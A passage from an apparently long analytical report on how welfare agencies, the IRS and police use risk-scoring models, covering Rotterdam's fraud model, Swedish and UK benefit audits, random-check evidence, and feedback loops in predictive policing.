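The 315 inputs included the length of a person's last relationship, whether the person played sports and how often they had emailed the city. About 20 concerned language. One of these recorded each recipient's spoken language as a number, and half the recipients had a 0, which the city could not explain.

Another 54 inputs recorded caseworkers' judgements, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article produced by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED. Caseworkers assessed people's appearance, attitude and ability to influence others. Where they could write a comment, the system turned any text into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as a note saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used in a risk score. People with poor Dutch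 were less likely to get comments on matters such as attitude, and in one of the journalists' test profiles the missing comments slightly raised the score.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the city's list of how much each input contributed to the model's predictions, scaled so that the top input gets 100. A high figure does not show whether the input raised or lowered scores.

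| Input | Importance | City removed it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.2 | Yes |
| Days exempt from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.8 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | No |
| Mother's age when her first child was born | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.9 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.3 | Yes |

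Van Schie and colleagues point out that very few of the 315 inputs record something a person did, such as missing an appointment. Some inputs record a good reason for not working, such as illness. The city's public description of the model, *Re-examining benefit recipients* in the Algorithm Register, states that it did not process age or health status, although age was its most important input.

An independent commission later judged which inputs a city could justify using. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, rejected assertiveness and professional appearance as too subjective, and free-text notes because reducing them to a 1 or a 0 loses their meaning. They accepted missed appointments, which are plausibly linked to whether someone is cooperating, and age, partly because cities already exempt people over pension age from these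 checks. That exemption doesn't obviously justify giving young people higher scores.

### What the label recorded

The model learned to predict whether an investigation would find that a payment did not match the recipient's circumstances. The mismatch could result from deliberate concealment or from a form filled in wrongly. The city attributes many violations to a rule that recipients must report small changes immediately, through a process many don't understand.

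Rotterdam itself named the project "analytics uitkeringsfraude", or benefit fraud analytics, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's court of audit. Yet officials object to calling the model a fraud detector. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, the mayor and aldermen wrote that the model selected people for a "re-examination", a periodic interview that mostly turns up mistakes. They wrote that fraud investigations were separate and began with a specific tip or signal, never with an algorithm.

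The officials' description fits the label better than the project's name does. Under that description, poor Dutch could legitimately raise someone's score as a clue to an incorrect payment, without implying dishonesty, because a person who struggles to read an official letter may well make more reporting mistakes. El Aazani and colleagues accept that low literacy can indicate a risk of mistakes, and would allow more use of such inputs if the city were offering help. They rejected that use in Rotterdam because they judged that the interviews worked more like strict inspections, whatever their formal status.

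Recipients' accounts support that judgement. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old woman whom the model selected in 2021. Investigators asked her to explain €150 that her brother had sent for her sixtieth birthday. They closed the case after more than five months and found no wrongdoing. An earlier investigation in 2015 had also found none.

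### Who was in the training data

The training cases came from random checks, anonymous tips, themed sweeps (all the men in one postcode, for example) and the model's own earlier flags, so they were not a random sample. The city would not disclose how each person had been selected. About half of the training cases were violations, compared with about 21% in the random checks. If tips were often right and mostly concerned women, for example, they could have made women look riskier than men.

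The city retrained the model each year partly on people the model had flagged, so a feedback loop was possible, but nobody has shown that one occurred. Measuring it would require records of how each person was selected and what the outcome was, for several years in a row.

The training data included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Even if those 52 had been a random sample and half had broken a rule, the estimated rate of rule-breaking among under-27s would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

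Youth raised scores more than any other characteristic. Changing only a person's age could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. The Pulitzer Center's article treats the model's scores for young people as worthless because they rested on so few cases. The small sample is a good reason to distrust the scores of under-27s, but it doesn't explain why scores also fell with age among older recipients, for whom the city had more than 12,000 records. It is unknown whether that decline reflects more violations among people in their thirties or a difference in how the city had picked them.

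### Scoring the same people twice

The journalists measured the effect of each input in two ways. The simpler one compared the real people in the data. They counted someone as flagged if their score fell in the top tenth of the training data, then compared, for example, the share of women flagged with the share of men. The resulting raw gap may come from another difference between the groups, such as age.

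To isolate the effect of gender, the team made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. They changed nothing else, so a person's two scores could differ only because of gender. They repeated this for the other inputs. Some inputs had to change together, since a person cannot be childless and have two children, and the team found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data.

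| Comparison | Raw gap | Gap with other inputs held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | Not reported | 2.22 times as likely to be flagged |
| Failing and passing the language requirement | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |
| Women and men | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely |
| Parents and non-parents | Slightly over 2 times | With one child, 1.09 times the overall flag rate |
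| Financial problems and none | More than 2 times | No overall figure reported |

The two columns can differ widely. Parents were about twice as likely as others to be flagged, but changing everyone's record to show a parent of one child hardly changed the flag rate. Most of the raw gap must therefore have come from things that accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

Being a woman raised the score, but other characteristics partly hid the effect. In an artificial dataset that the journalists built to resemble the real one, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged, even though the model scored a woman higher than an otherwise identical man. An auditor who compared only flag rates in that dataset would have concluded that the model, if anything, disadvantaged men.

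The figure for poor Dutch comes from changing all the language inputs at once. It may understate the disadvantage, because caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the language requirement were unlikely to find work soon, and the test did not change those judgements. Language is also a rough proxy for origin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people by language amounts to indirect discrimination by origin, although the city points out that some people born in Rotterdam have low literacy.

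Money trouble is the input most relevant to the worry that a fraud detector scores poverty, but the main figure for it is only a raw gap. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* gives somewhat better evidence by changing one hypothetical recipient step by step. The journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list where people ranked above 27,000 were likely to be investigated. Changing him to a woman raised the rank by 4,542 places, adding two children raised it by another 2,134, and adding the end of a long relationship raised it by 3,267. The recipient then ranked 26,758th, just below the threshold. Adding difficulty paying bills raised the rank by another 1,959 places, which put the recipient over the threshold.

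For this person, then, being short of money made the difference between no investigation and a likely one. One example can't establish the average effect, and because the inputs interact, changing them in another order would give steps of different sizes. The journalists also approximated the list from the mean and spread of the city's scores.

When every record in the dataset was changed to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% of people scored above the threshold, over five times as many as when every record was changed to describe a single Dutch man. The gap shows how far a set of lawful characteristics could move a score while the rest of the file stayed the same. It doesn't measure the effect of being a migrant or a mother, because the two profiles differed in many inputs at once.

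### How often a flag was right

In Rotterdam's internal evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection at finding violations. Random checks found violations in about 21% of cases, so a flag should have been right about 31.5% of the time. On this estimate, roughly two in three people flagged had no violation, deliberate or accidental.

| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people picked at random | 210 | 790 |
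| 1,000 people picked by the model | 315 | 685 |

The estimate depends on how the city measured the 50%, which Lighthouse Reports does not specify. If the test cases resembled the training data, with violations in half of them, 75% of the flags in the test would have been correct, a likelihood ratio of 3. At a base rate of 21%, the same ratio would make 44% of flags correct in ordinary use, so most people flagged would still have had no violation. The real figure could be lower, because recognising the kinds of people who attract tips improves a model's score on such test cases.

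Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". The curve does lie close to the line for random selection, but her verdict is somewhat too harsh if the city's figure is right. To find 315 violations by random selection, investigators would have to check about 1,500 people, 1,185 of whom had done nothing wrong. With the model, they would find as many by checking 1,000 people, 685 of whom had done nothing wrong.

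The best argument for using the model is that it directs interviews at people whom there is good reason to check. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy review of a planned successor, makes this argument and describes the interviews as quite a burden. But random checks spread that burden over everyone, while the model placed it disproportionately on young people, women and people with poor Dutch. Those among them who had followed the rules could expect high scores again the next year.

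### What the audit could not establish

The tests are unusually strong evidence of what the model responded to, but not of whether people with poor Dutch or money trouble had more incorrect payments. The journalists asked for outcomes by group, but the city refused, so they could not calculate separate false positive rates for women and men, or for people with good and poor Dutch. They also could not tell which of the 12,707 cases were random checks.

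The audit therefore supplies only half of the evidence for drift. The model's low overall accuracy makes it plausible that many inputs were only weakly connected with violations, but it doesn't show which ones. The case for drift is stronger if the claim is about intentional fraud, because the label did not distinguish fraud from mistakes.

The data were also unrepresentative. Scores in them were higher than among ordinary recipients, which made the journalists' threshold higher than the real one. A threshold closer to the real one would have flagged nearly half of the imaginary migrant mothers instead of 26%. Other thresholds gave similar patterns. Some of the invented people were improbable, such as parents over 60 with a small child, though tests on the artificial dataset mostly agreed with the main results. The audit also covered only one year's model. About 70% of its inputs had been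 in the 2017–18 version too, but their effects could have been different.

### The city's reply and the end of the model

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and told the journalists that its own tests had produced similar results. It conceded that the model could never be completely free of bias and that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It also stressed that the model only chose whom to invite. An official then examined each case in the same way and, according to the privacy review, did not know how it had been selected.

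If officials really didn't know, the score could not have prejudiced them. That is a better safeguard than VeriPol or exam software offers, though it protects people more from a wrong decision than from the investigation itself. The model was also not the only source of harm. A man whom the Pulitzer Center calls Oran spent three years fighting a fraud accusation over a family loan before he cleared his name in court and recovered €6,000. His score was in the top 15%, but he had been selected by a themed check on single men, not by the algorithm.

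Rotterdam put the model on hold in 2021, before the journalists published their results in March 2023. The city had changed the selection of inputs four times and found that it could not eliminate the bias. In April 2021, Rekenkamer Rotterdam had warned that inputs such as low literacy could produce biased results and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The auditors also found that recipients could not see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation, and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed older methods. An alderman still maintained that year that the model's inputs and output were not biased.

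Developers then began work on a simpler successor whose scores officials could explain to the people concerned. They planned to train it only on people the city had chosen at random, so that the bias of tips and sweeps would not carry over. This would have dealt with selective labels, but not with a label that mixed mistakes and fraud. The city paused the project in 2023 and later abandoned it because it could not rule out bias related to nationality or origin. By then, Rotterdam was choosing people for re-examination at random. Amsterdam went on to try a redesigned model of its own.

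## Audits that compare flags with outcomes: benefits, student grants and taxes

The journalists who obtained Rotterdam's model could run it but never learned what investigators had found. Auditors of some tax and benefit systems have had records of outcomes but no access to the model. Those records are most useful where the agency also checks some people at random.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

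The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits about one return in 200. It also audits a small random sample of returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people underreport. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses 71,878 of these random audits to assess the IRS's ordinary ones.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one that should give too low a figure and one too high. North Carolina voter records, in which voters state their own race, supported this reasoning. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

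The IRS audits claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to working people on low and middle incomes, more often than most taxpayers. Black taxpayers may be more likely to claim the credit, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was about as large among claimants alone, at 2.9 to 4.4 times.

The IRS used a program that combines hand-written rules with risk scores to choose about three-quarters of the claimants it audited. The program's details are confidential, but its inputs include tax returns, birth records and child custody records, and exclude race and address. Under the rule at issue, claimants can count a child only if the child is a relative who lived with them for more than half the year. According to government documents, the program targets claims that don't meet the conditions for such credits.

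To test whether this target caused the gap, Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them to audit, which is the IRS's audit rate for claimants. The table uses the method that gives the lower estimate of the gap.

| How claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
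| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax reversed the gap. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't qualify (27% against 16%), possibly because the rules fit some families badly. For example, an unmarried partner who helps support a child may not be allowed to claim that child. But such an error can't cost more than the credits are worth. The largest sums of underreported tax came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared eligible for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

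The gap came mainly from a decision about which violations to look for, which is mostly a different problem from drift. In the simulation that targeted predicted overclaims, 89% of the chosen returns underreported tax and 86% overclaimed a credit, so the detector was finding real violations.

Prediction may have added to the disparity in a way that is closer to drift. Choosing claimants by their actual overclaims would make Black claimants 1.9 times as likely as others to be audited, and choosing them by predicted overclaims raises this to 2.6 times. The researchers suggest that the available data, such as custody records, may be less informative about Black claimants' families. If so, some people with unusual but lawful households would look like people making false claims. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not publish an analysis of the IRS's own model.

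The 89% also doesn't carry over to the IRS's ordinary audits. The IRS conducts almost all of its ordinary audits of this credit by mail, and it generally refuses the claim if the claimant doesn't reply in time. An unanswered letter can look the same in the records as a false claim, so a model trained on those records could learn to identify people who have trouble answering letters.

The best defence of the current target is its lower cost. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Targeting all underreported tax would raise the share of these more expensive audits from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then cost about $310 more, but in the simulations it would also find about $4,200 more in underreported tax. On these figures, the change looks worthwhile even if the IRS failed to collect much of the money, although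 a shortage of trained examiners might force it to audit fewer claimants.

### Any underpayment or dollars underpaid

A similar choice affects how often rich and poor taxpayers are audited. A model can predict either whether someone underpaid or by how much. Suppose a waiter has a 60% chance of having underpaid by $500, and a business owner has a 30% chance of having underpaid by $50,000. A model that predicts whether someone underpaid ranks the waiter higher, while one that predicts the amount ranks the owner higher, because the expected underpayment is $15,000 for the owner and $300 for the waiter.

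*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) compared two prediction targets in simulated audits using IRS data. Predicting the dollar amount underpaid moved audits substantially towards high earners and raised more revenue. When the target was whether a taxpayer had underpaid at all, more flexible machine-learning models moved audits from high earners to people on middle incomes.

This happened even though, in the random audits, the share of people who understated their tax rose steadily with income. The ranking depends on each person's score rather than the group's average, so if low earners' mistakes are easier to predict, some low earners will get very high scores even though most of the group reports correctly.

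The simulations don't prove that this choice caused the IRS's actual audit pattern. In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other income group except people earning nearly $1 million. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* connects the high rates among low earners with the IRS's focus on checking claims by mail before paying refunds, a policy about what to check and how.

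### Parents of sick children in Sweden

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child, and it has used a learned model to choose which applications to investigate. It keeps the model's inputs secret. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained results from 2017 through the agency's supervisory body, after the agency had refused to release them. The data cover 1,047 applicants chosen at random and 5,082 chosen by the model, and show whether investigators found a mistake in each application.

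| Comparison | Chance of selection | Chance of selection if the application had no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background compared with Swedish | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree compared with a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below-median income compared with above | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

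The strongest evidence against the model concerns its selection of women. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, though with only about 460 men and 590 women, the sample could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. But the model's selections of women were correct slightly less often than its selections of men. If it had selected more women because they were riskier, those selections should have been correct at least as often.

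The evidence for the other three groups is mixed. The model wrongly selected people without degrees over three times as often as graduates, but its selections of them were also right more often, which suggests that it had picked up some real differences. Lighthouse Reports points out that all these groups still made up a larger share of the model's selections than of the people who had made mistakes in the random sample. Both findings can be true because the model selected only about 0.5% of some 978,000 applicants, and small differences between groups can become large at such a high threshold. Because the model selected so few people, each group's average risk of a wrongful selection was below 1% or not far above it.

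Like Rotterdam's, the label records mistakes whether or not they were deliberate, yet the agency automatically sends the applicants with the highest scores to investigators who look for intentional fraud. The agency's estimate of how much fraud exists is also questionable. Caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of a random sample of applications but did not establish intent. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, which classified almost a quarter of the faulty applications as fraudulent. A threshold of four days would have reduced that share to about 6%. The agency would not explain its choice of threshold, saying that an explanation would help people commit fraud.

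Criminal cases give only a lower bound on fraud because intent is hard to prove. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's own procedure for checking that its models treat groups equally. The procedure is also lenient, since it would pass a model that selected nearly four times as many women as men. The agency's other reply was that its models are more accurate than random selection. That may well be true, but it doesn't show who is harmed by the errors.

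Computer Weekly reports that the agency has suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened. The outcomes show that the model made errors more often for some groups than for others, but they can't show which lawful traits raised a score, because nobody outside the agency has been able to test the model.

### Universal Credit advances in the United Kingdom

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first regular payment. The Advances Model uses characteristics of the claim to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP trained it on the outcomes of past requests. The department has withheld the list of inputs, arguing that fraudsters could use it.

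An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In July 2025 the department published a fuller analysis covering the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to staff with how often staff then refused the advance. The department counts a referral as correct if staff refused the advance.

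| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Share of referrals judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 times | 1.22 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
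| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The model failed most clearly on people aged 55 to 65. It referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff agreed with those referrals little more than half as often. It referred people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as the 35 to 44 group, and staff agreed 0.23 times as often, but people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepts that the model does not work as well as expected for older claimants and has promised to retrain it.

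The department counts an outcome as good if its two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. Couples pass this test because both of their ratios are below 1. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and staff agreed with referrals of couples only a quarter as often as with referrals of single people. If 40% of single people's referrals were correct, only about 10% of couples' would be. A test based on the size of the ratios would have counted this as one of the model's worst results.

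The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Referrals from this group were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, as one would expect if fraudulent requests were more common among claims in its members' names. Even so, a non-UK national with an honest request was more than twice as likely to be checked as a UK national with one. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high rate for a group does not mean that its members commit more fraud. That is fair, but it also means that honest people can look suspicious because their real circumstances resemble the ones fraudsters invent.

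The Independent Monitoring Authority, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, examined confidential information about the model. The watchdog reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor, and concludes that the citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage. The finding about inputs may be correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because other features can act as proxies for nationality. The watchdog does not explain how its conclusion fits with the higher referral rate.

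The department could not test for bias by race, sex or most other characteristics protected by equality law, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about them. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination, Civil Service World reports.

### What the department's random sample could answer

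The department does send a random sample of advance requests to staff, and compares it with the model's referrals to show that the model is 2.9 times as effective. It says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means the same fraction of each kind, because if half the sample were high-risk requests, the model's success rate could be at most twice that of the sample.

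But the published comparison between groups covers only requests that the model referred, so it can't show how common fraud is among all requests from non-UK nationals, or how many fraudulent requests the model missed in each group. The random sample could help answer both questions if the department broke down the results by group.

"Fraudulent" here also means that an employee refused the request, not that anyone proved fraud. The staff see model referrals mixed with control cases and are not told which are which, so the score is unlikely to influence them directly. But if they tended to disbelieve certain groups, both the model's training data and its test results would reflect this.

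The department's main defence is that checks are brief and that the alternative would be to check everyone. Until it introduced the model and other controls, it required claimants to attend an appointment in person before receiving an advance. The median delay is now one day for referred requests that staff approve. That is a much smaller burden than Rotterdam's investigations, though even one day may matter to someone who needs an advance to buy food.

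The direct savings are small too. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, puts them at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Schofield credits the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. Schofield also says the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent, so the control sample seems to be used only to monitor the model.

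### A denial and a new test

In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld and how the results differed between protected groups. The department gave none of these figures and replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

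This can be literally true of the Advances Model, because it refers a request for payment to an employee, who approves or refuses it. But the model outputs a probability of fraud, and the department calls the model a fraud prevention control. A reader who knew only the October answer could easily conclude that no such model existed.

The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review. Staff make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. These reviews check whether a claim is accurate, so selection is again not a direct referral for fraud investigation. That distinction is reasonable if reviewers don't treat mistakes as fraud, but it matters less to claimants if a review feels like an accusation, as Rotterdam's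 interviews did.

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's account of internal documents, describes disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in several earlier pilot models as well as the Advances Model. Like any gap in flags, these disparities could reflect drift, real differences in violations or both.

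### Denmark's search for hidden partners

The public evidence on several other systems is mainly documents and code. In Denmark, single parents and single pensioners can receive higher payments than people who live with a partner. The national benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses a model called "Really Single" to look for claimants who may be hiding a partner. Amnesty International investigated the agency in 2024 and identified up to 60 models, including this one.

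One of the model's inputs is whether a person has an "unusual" or "atypical" living pattern or family arrangement. This is the clearest case of an agency treating a lawful way of life as evidence of a violation. The rule forbids concealing a partner, but it allows people to live with grandparents, share a home with friends or keep an address far from their relatives. Somebody had to decide which arrangements were unusual, so this input reflects a human judgement even if a learning algorithm set its weight.

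The agency has defended its collection of personal data as having a legal basis. This addresses privacy, but not whether people in unusual households hide partners more often than anyone else. Amnesty International asked for access to the code and data, which might have helped to answer that question, but the agency refused. The documents therefore show that the model uses information about lawful living arrangements, but not how much those arrangements change a score or how many innocent people the agency investigates as a result.

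### France's score for family benefits

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has used a learned score since about 2010 to choose households for inspection. The score covers households that include roughly 32 million people. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions and found that the score was higher for people who had a low income, were unemployed, received the minimum-income benefit, spent a large share of their income on rent, or received the disability allowance while working.

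The CNAF trained the score on several thousand case files that it had chosen at random and investigated thoroughly, a major advantage over Rotterdam's selective labels. Poor households probably do receive more incorrect payments, at least partly because the benefits they depend on change with income and require frequent reports.

But the label records overpayments, not fraud. A disabled person who starts work may score highly because, like the irregular earners in the earlier example, they have more changes to report. The agency says that it is looking for incorrect payments, which is consistent with the label, and that an inspector decides each case. The remaining objection is that the people with the most complicated benefits also face the most intrusive checks.

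Lighthouse Reports, which also obtained code for the French system, never obtained outcome data showing whether the people the system flagged had committed fraud. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International's French branch, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the use of the score. They argue that it discriminates and violates data protection law.

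### Dutch students who lived near their parents

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid a larger grant to students who had left their parents' home. Students broke the rules if they claimed this grant while still living with their parents. From 2012 until 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help choose students for checks, which could include a visit to the registered address and questions to neighbours.

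This profile was the hand-written formula described earlier, so it had no training label. Younger students, those on lower vocational courses and those living close to their parents scored higher. Living close by is a plausible clue, since a student gains less from moving two streets away than from moving to another city for a course. It is much less obvious why vocational students should score higher.

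DUO checked students with a migration background disproportionately often, although its profile did not include ethnic origin. These students are more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents. In 2023, lawyers told Dutch journalists that almost all the accused students they represented had a migration background. These clients were not a representative sample, but later analyses of the selection process also found a disparity. The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, and later that year it set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 students.

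The government made the repayments because DUO had obtained its evidence through a discriminatory selection process. A student may have been selected unfairly and still have broken the rule by living at home, so the number repaid is not a count of false positives.

### What random checks settle that documents cannot

Documents can be better evidence than outcomes of what an agency intended. DUO's formula shows which traits its staff treated as suspicious, while Sweden's outcome data don't show which inputs the system used. But an agency's beliefs about who breaks the rules may be correct, and someone reading only the Danish or Dutch criteria can't tell whether they help find rule-breakers or only reflect prejudice.

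To test whether unusual households are more likely to be hiding a partner, the Danish agency could randomly select 1,000 unusual and 1,000 ordinary households from those receiving payments for single people, then investigate them all in the same way. If about 5% of each group were hiding a partner, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A difference near zero would show that an unusual household was, at best, a very weak clue. A large difference would support using it to choose whom to check, although most people in unusual households might still be innocent.

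The American random audits showed that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. With only the ordinary audits as evidence, the IRS could have argued that it audited more Black claimants because they underreported more.

Random checks intrude on people whom nobody has reason to suspect. They also include too few people from small groups unless the sample is very large or auditors deliberately oversample those groups. A simple random sample of 10,000 advance requests would include only about ten from people aged 66 or over.

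## Predictive policing: simulations, crime records and a field experiment

Police cannot search a random sample of homes to measure how much crime each district has, the way a tax agency can audit a random sample of returns. Systems that predict crime therefore learn from crimes that somebody reported or an officer found. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a cautiously favourable review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, divides these systems into place-based ones, which forecast where and when crimes will happen, and person-based ones, which forecast who will be involved.

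### How crime gets into the records

PredPol, one of the first and most widely used place-based systems, came out in 2011. It marks 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol during a shift. Its algorithm derives from one that predicts earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate for a place is a constant background rate plus a contribution from each past crime there, and each contribution shrinks over time. The only inputs are the type, place and time of recorded crimes. Residents of a marked square may meet the police more often, although living there breaks no rule and the marking is not an accusation against any of them.

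Victims and witnesses report some crimes, and officers discover others on patrol. A burglary usually has a victim who might call the police, but drug possession doesn't, so records of it depend heavily on where officers look. Suppose people in two districts each report 100 burglaries a year. Officers also record 20 offences such as loitering, begging and drug possession in the first district and 200 in the second, where they spend more time. If police assigned patrols in proportion to burglaries, the districts would get equal shares, but if they counted all recorded crime, the second would get 71%.

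PredPol's chief executive told the technology news organisation The Markup (2021) that the company advises police to leave out offences that have no clear victim and depend on officers' discretion, such as drug crimes. Some departments included them anyway. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences and many others of drink-driving and traffic offences.

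### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model patrols that follow past crime records and then add to them. They imagine one officer, two districts and an urn that holds a ball for every recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other district that day add no balls.

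In Ensign and colleagues' example, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. B therefore has 52.4% of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols. They prove that B's share of the patrols tends to 100% instead.

The table shows a simplified version with 1,000 patrols per round. Each round's patrols are divided in proportion to records from the previous round only. The figures are averages and do not include random variation.

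| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

The allocation of patrols in round 2 is exactly right, but the crime counts it produces are not directly comparable, because 524 patrols found 58 crimes and 476 patrols found 48. The system ignores the difference in patrols, so it counts B's slightly higher crime rate again in every round.

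The loop is far slower if the system never discards old records. An officer who started with ten records from each district would need more than 30 years of daily patrols to raise B's share to about 60%, if we again ignore chance. The proof therefore establishes where the loop ends, but not that any city would reach that point soon. Systems that rely on recent data are more vulnerable to the loop, and Ensign and colleagues gave their simulated PredPol only the previous 180 days of records.

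Chance also affects where patrols go. If the two districts have identical crime rates and start with one record each, B's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A few lucky finds in the first weeks can decide that share, and the officer never learns that the crime rates are the same.

Crimes reported by the public weaken the feedback loop, since people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of daily drug use in two Oakland districts. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them when only crimes discovered by officers were counted. If reports and discoveries count equally and both match the true rates, their formula gives it about 60%, a fairly small error. In their simulations of PredPol itself, however, the system still seemed prone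 to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

Their correction discards records from each place in proportion to its share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to B, it discards 90% of the crimes officers discover in B and 10% of those they discover in A. Applied to round 25 in the table, this would keep about 9.2 of the 100 records from B and 8.4 of the 9.2 from A. That matches the true ratio of 1.1, so the next round's patrols would return to 524 in B and 476 in A. A police department could filter its data this way without changing the software. In the simulations, the corrected PredPol fluctuated around the right share.

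The correction works only if the crimes officers find per patrol are proportional to the crimes people commit. Suppose officers in B start searching more people and so record twice as many crimes per patrol, although people there commit no more crime than before. The corrected system would then send 69% of patrols to B, because it adjusts for where officers go but not for what they do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail under such conditions.

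*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found the same tendency in a more detailed model of Baltimore. Simulated patrols were spread less evenly among neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day.

### Drug records in Oakland

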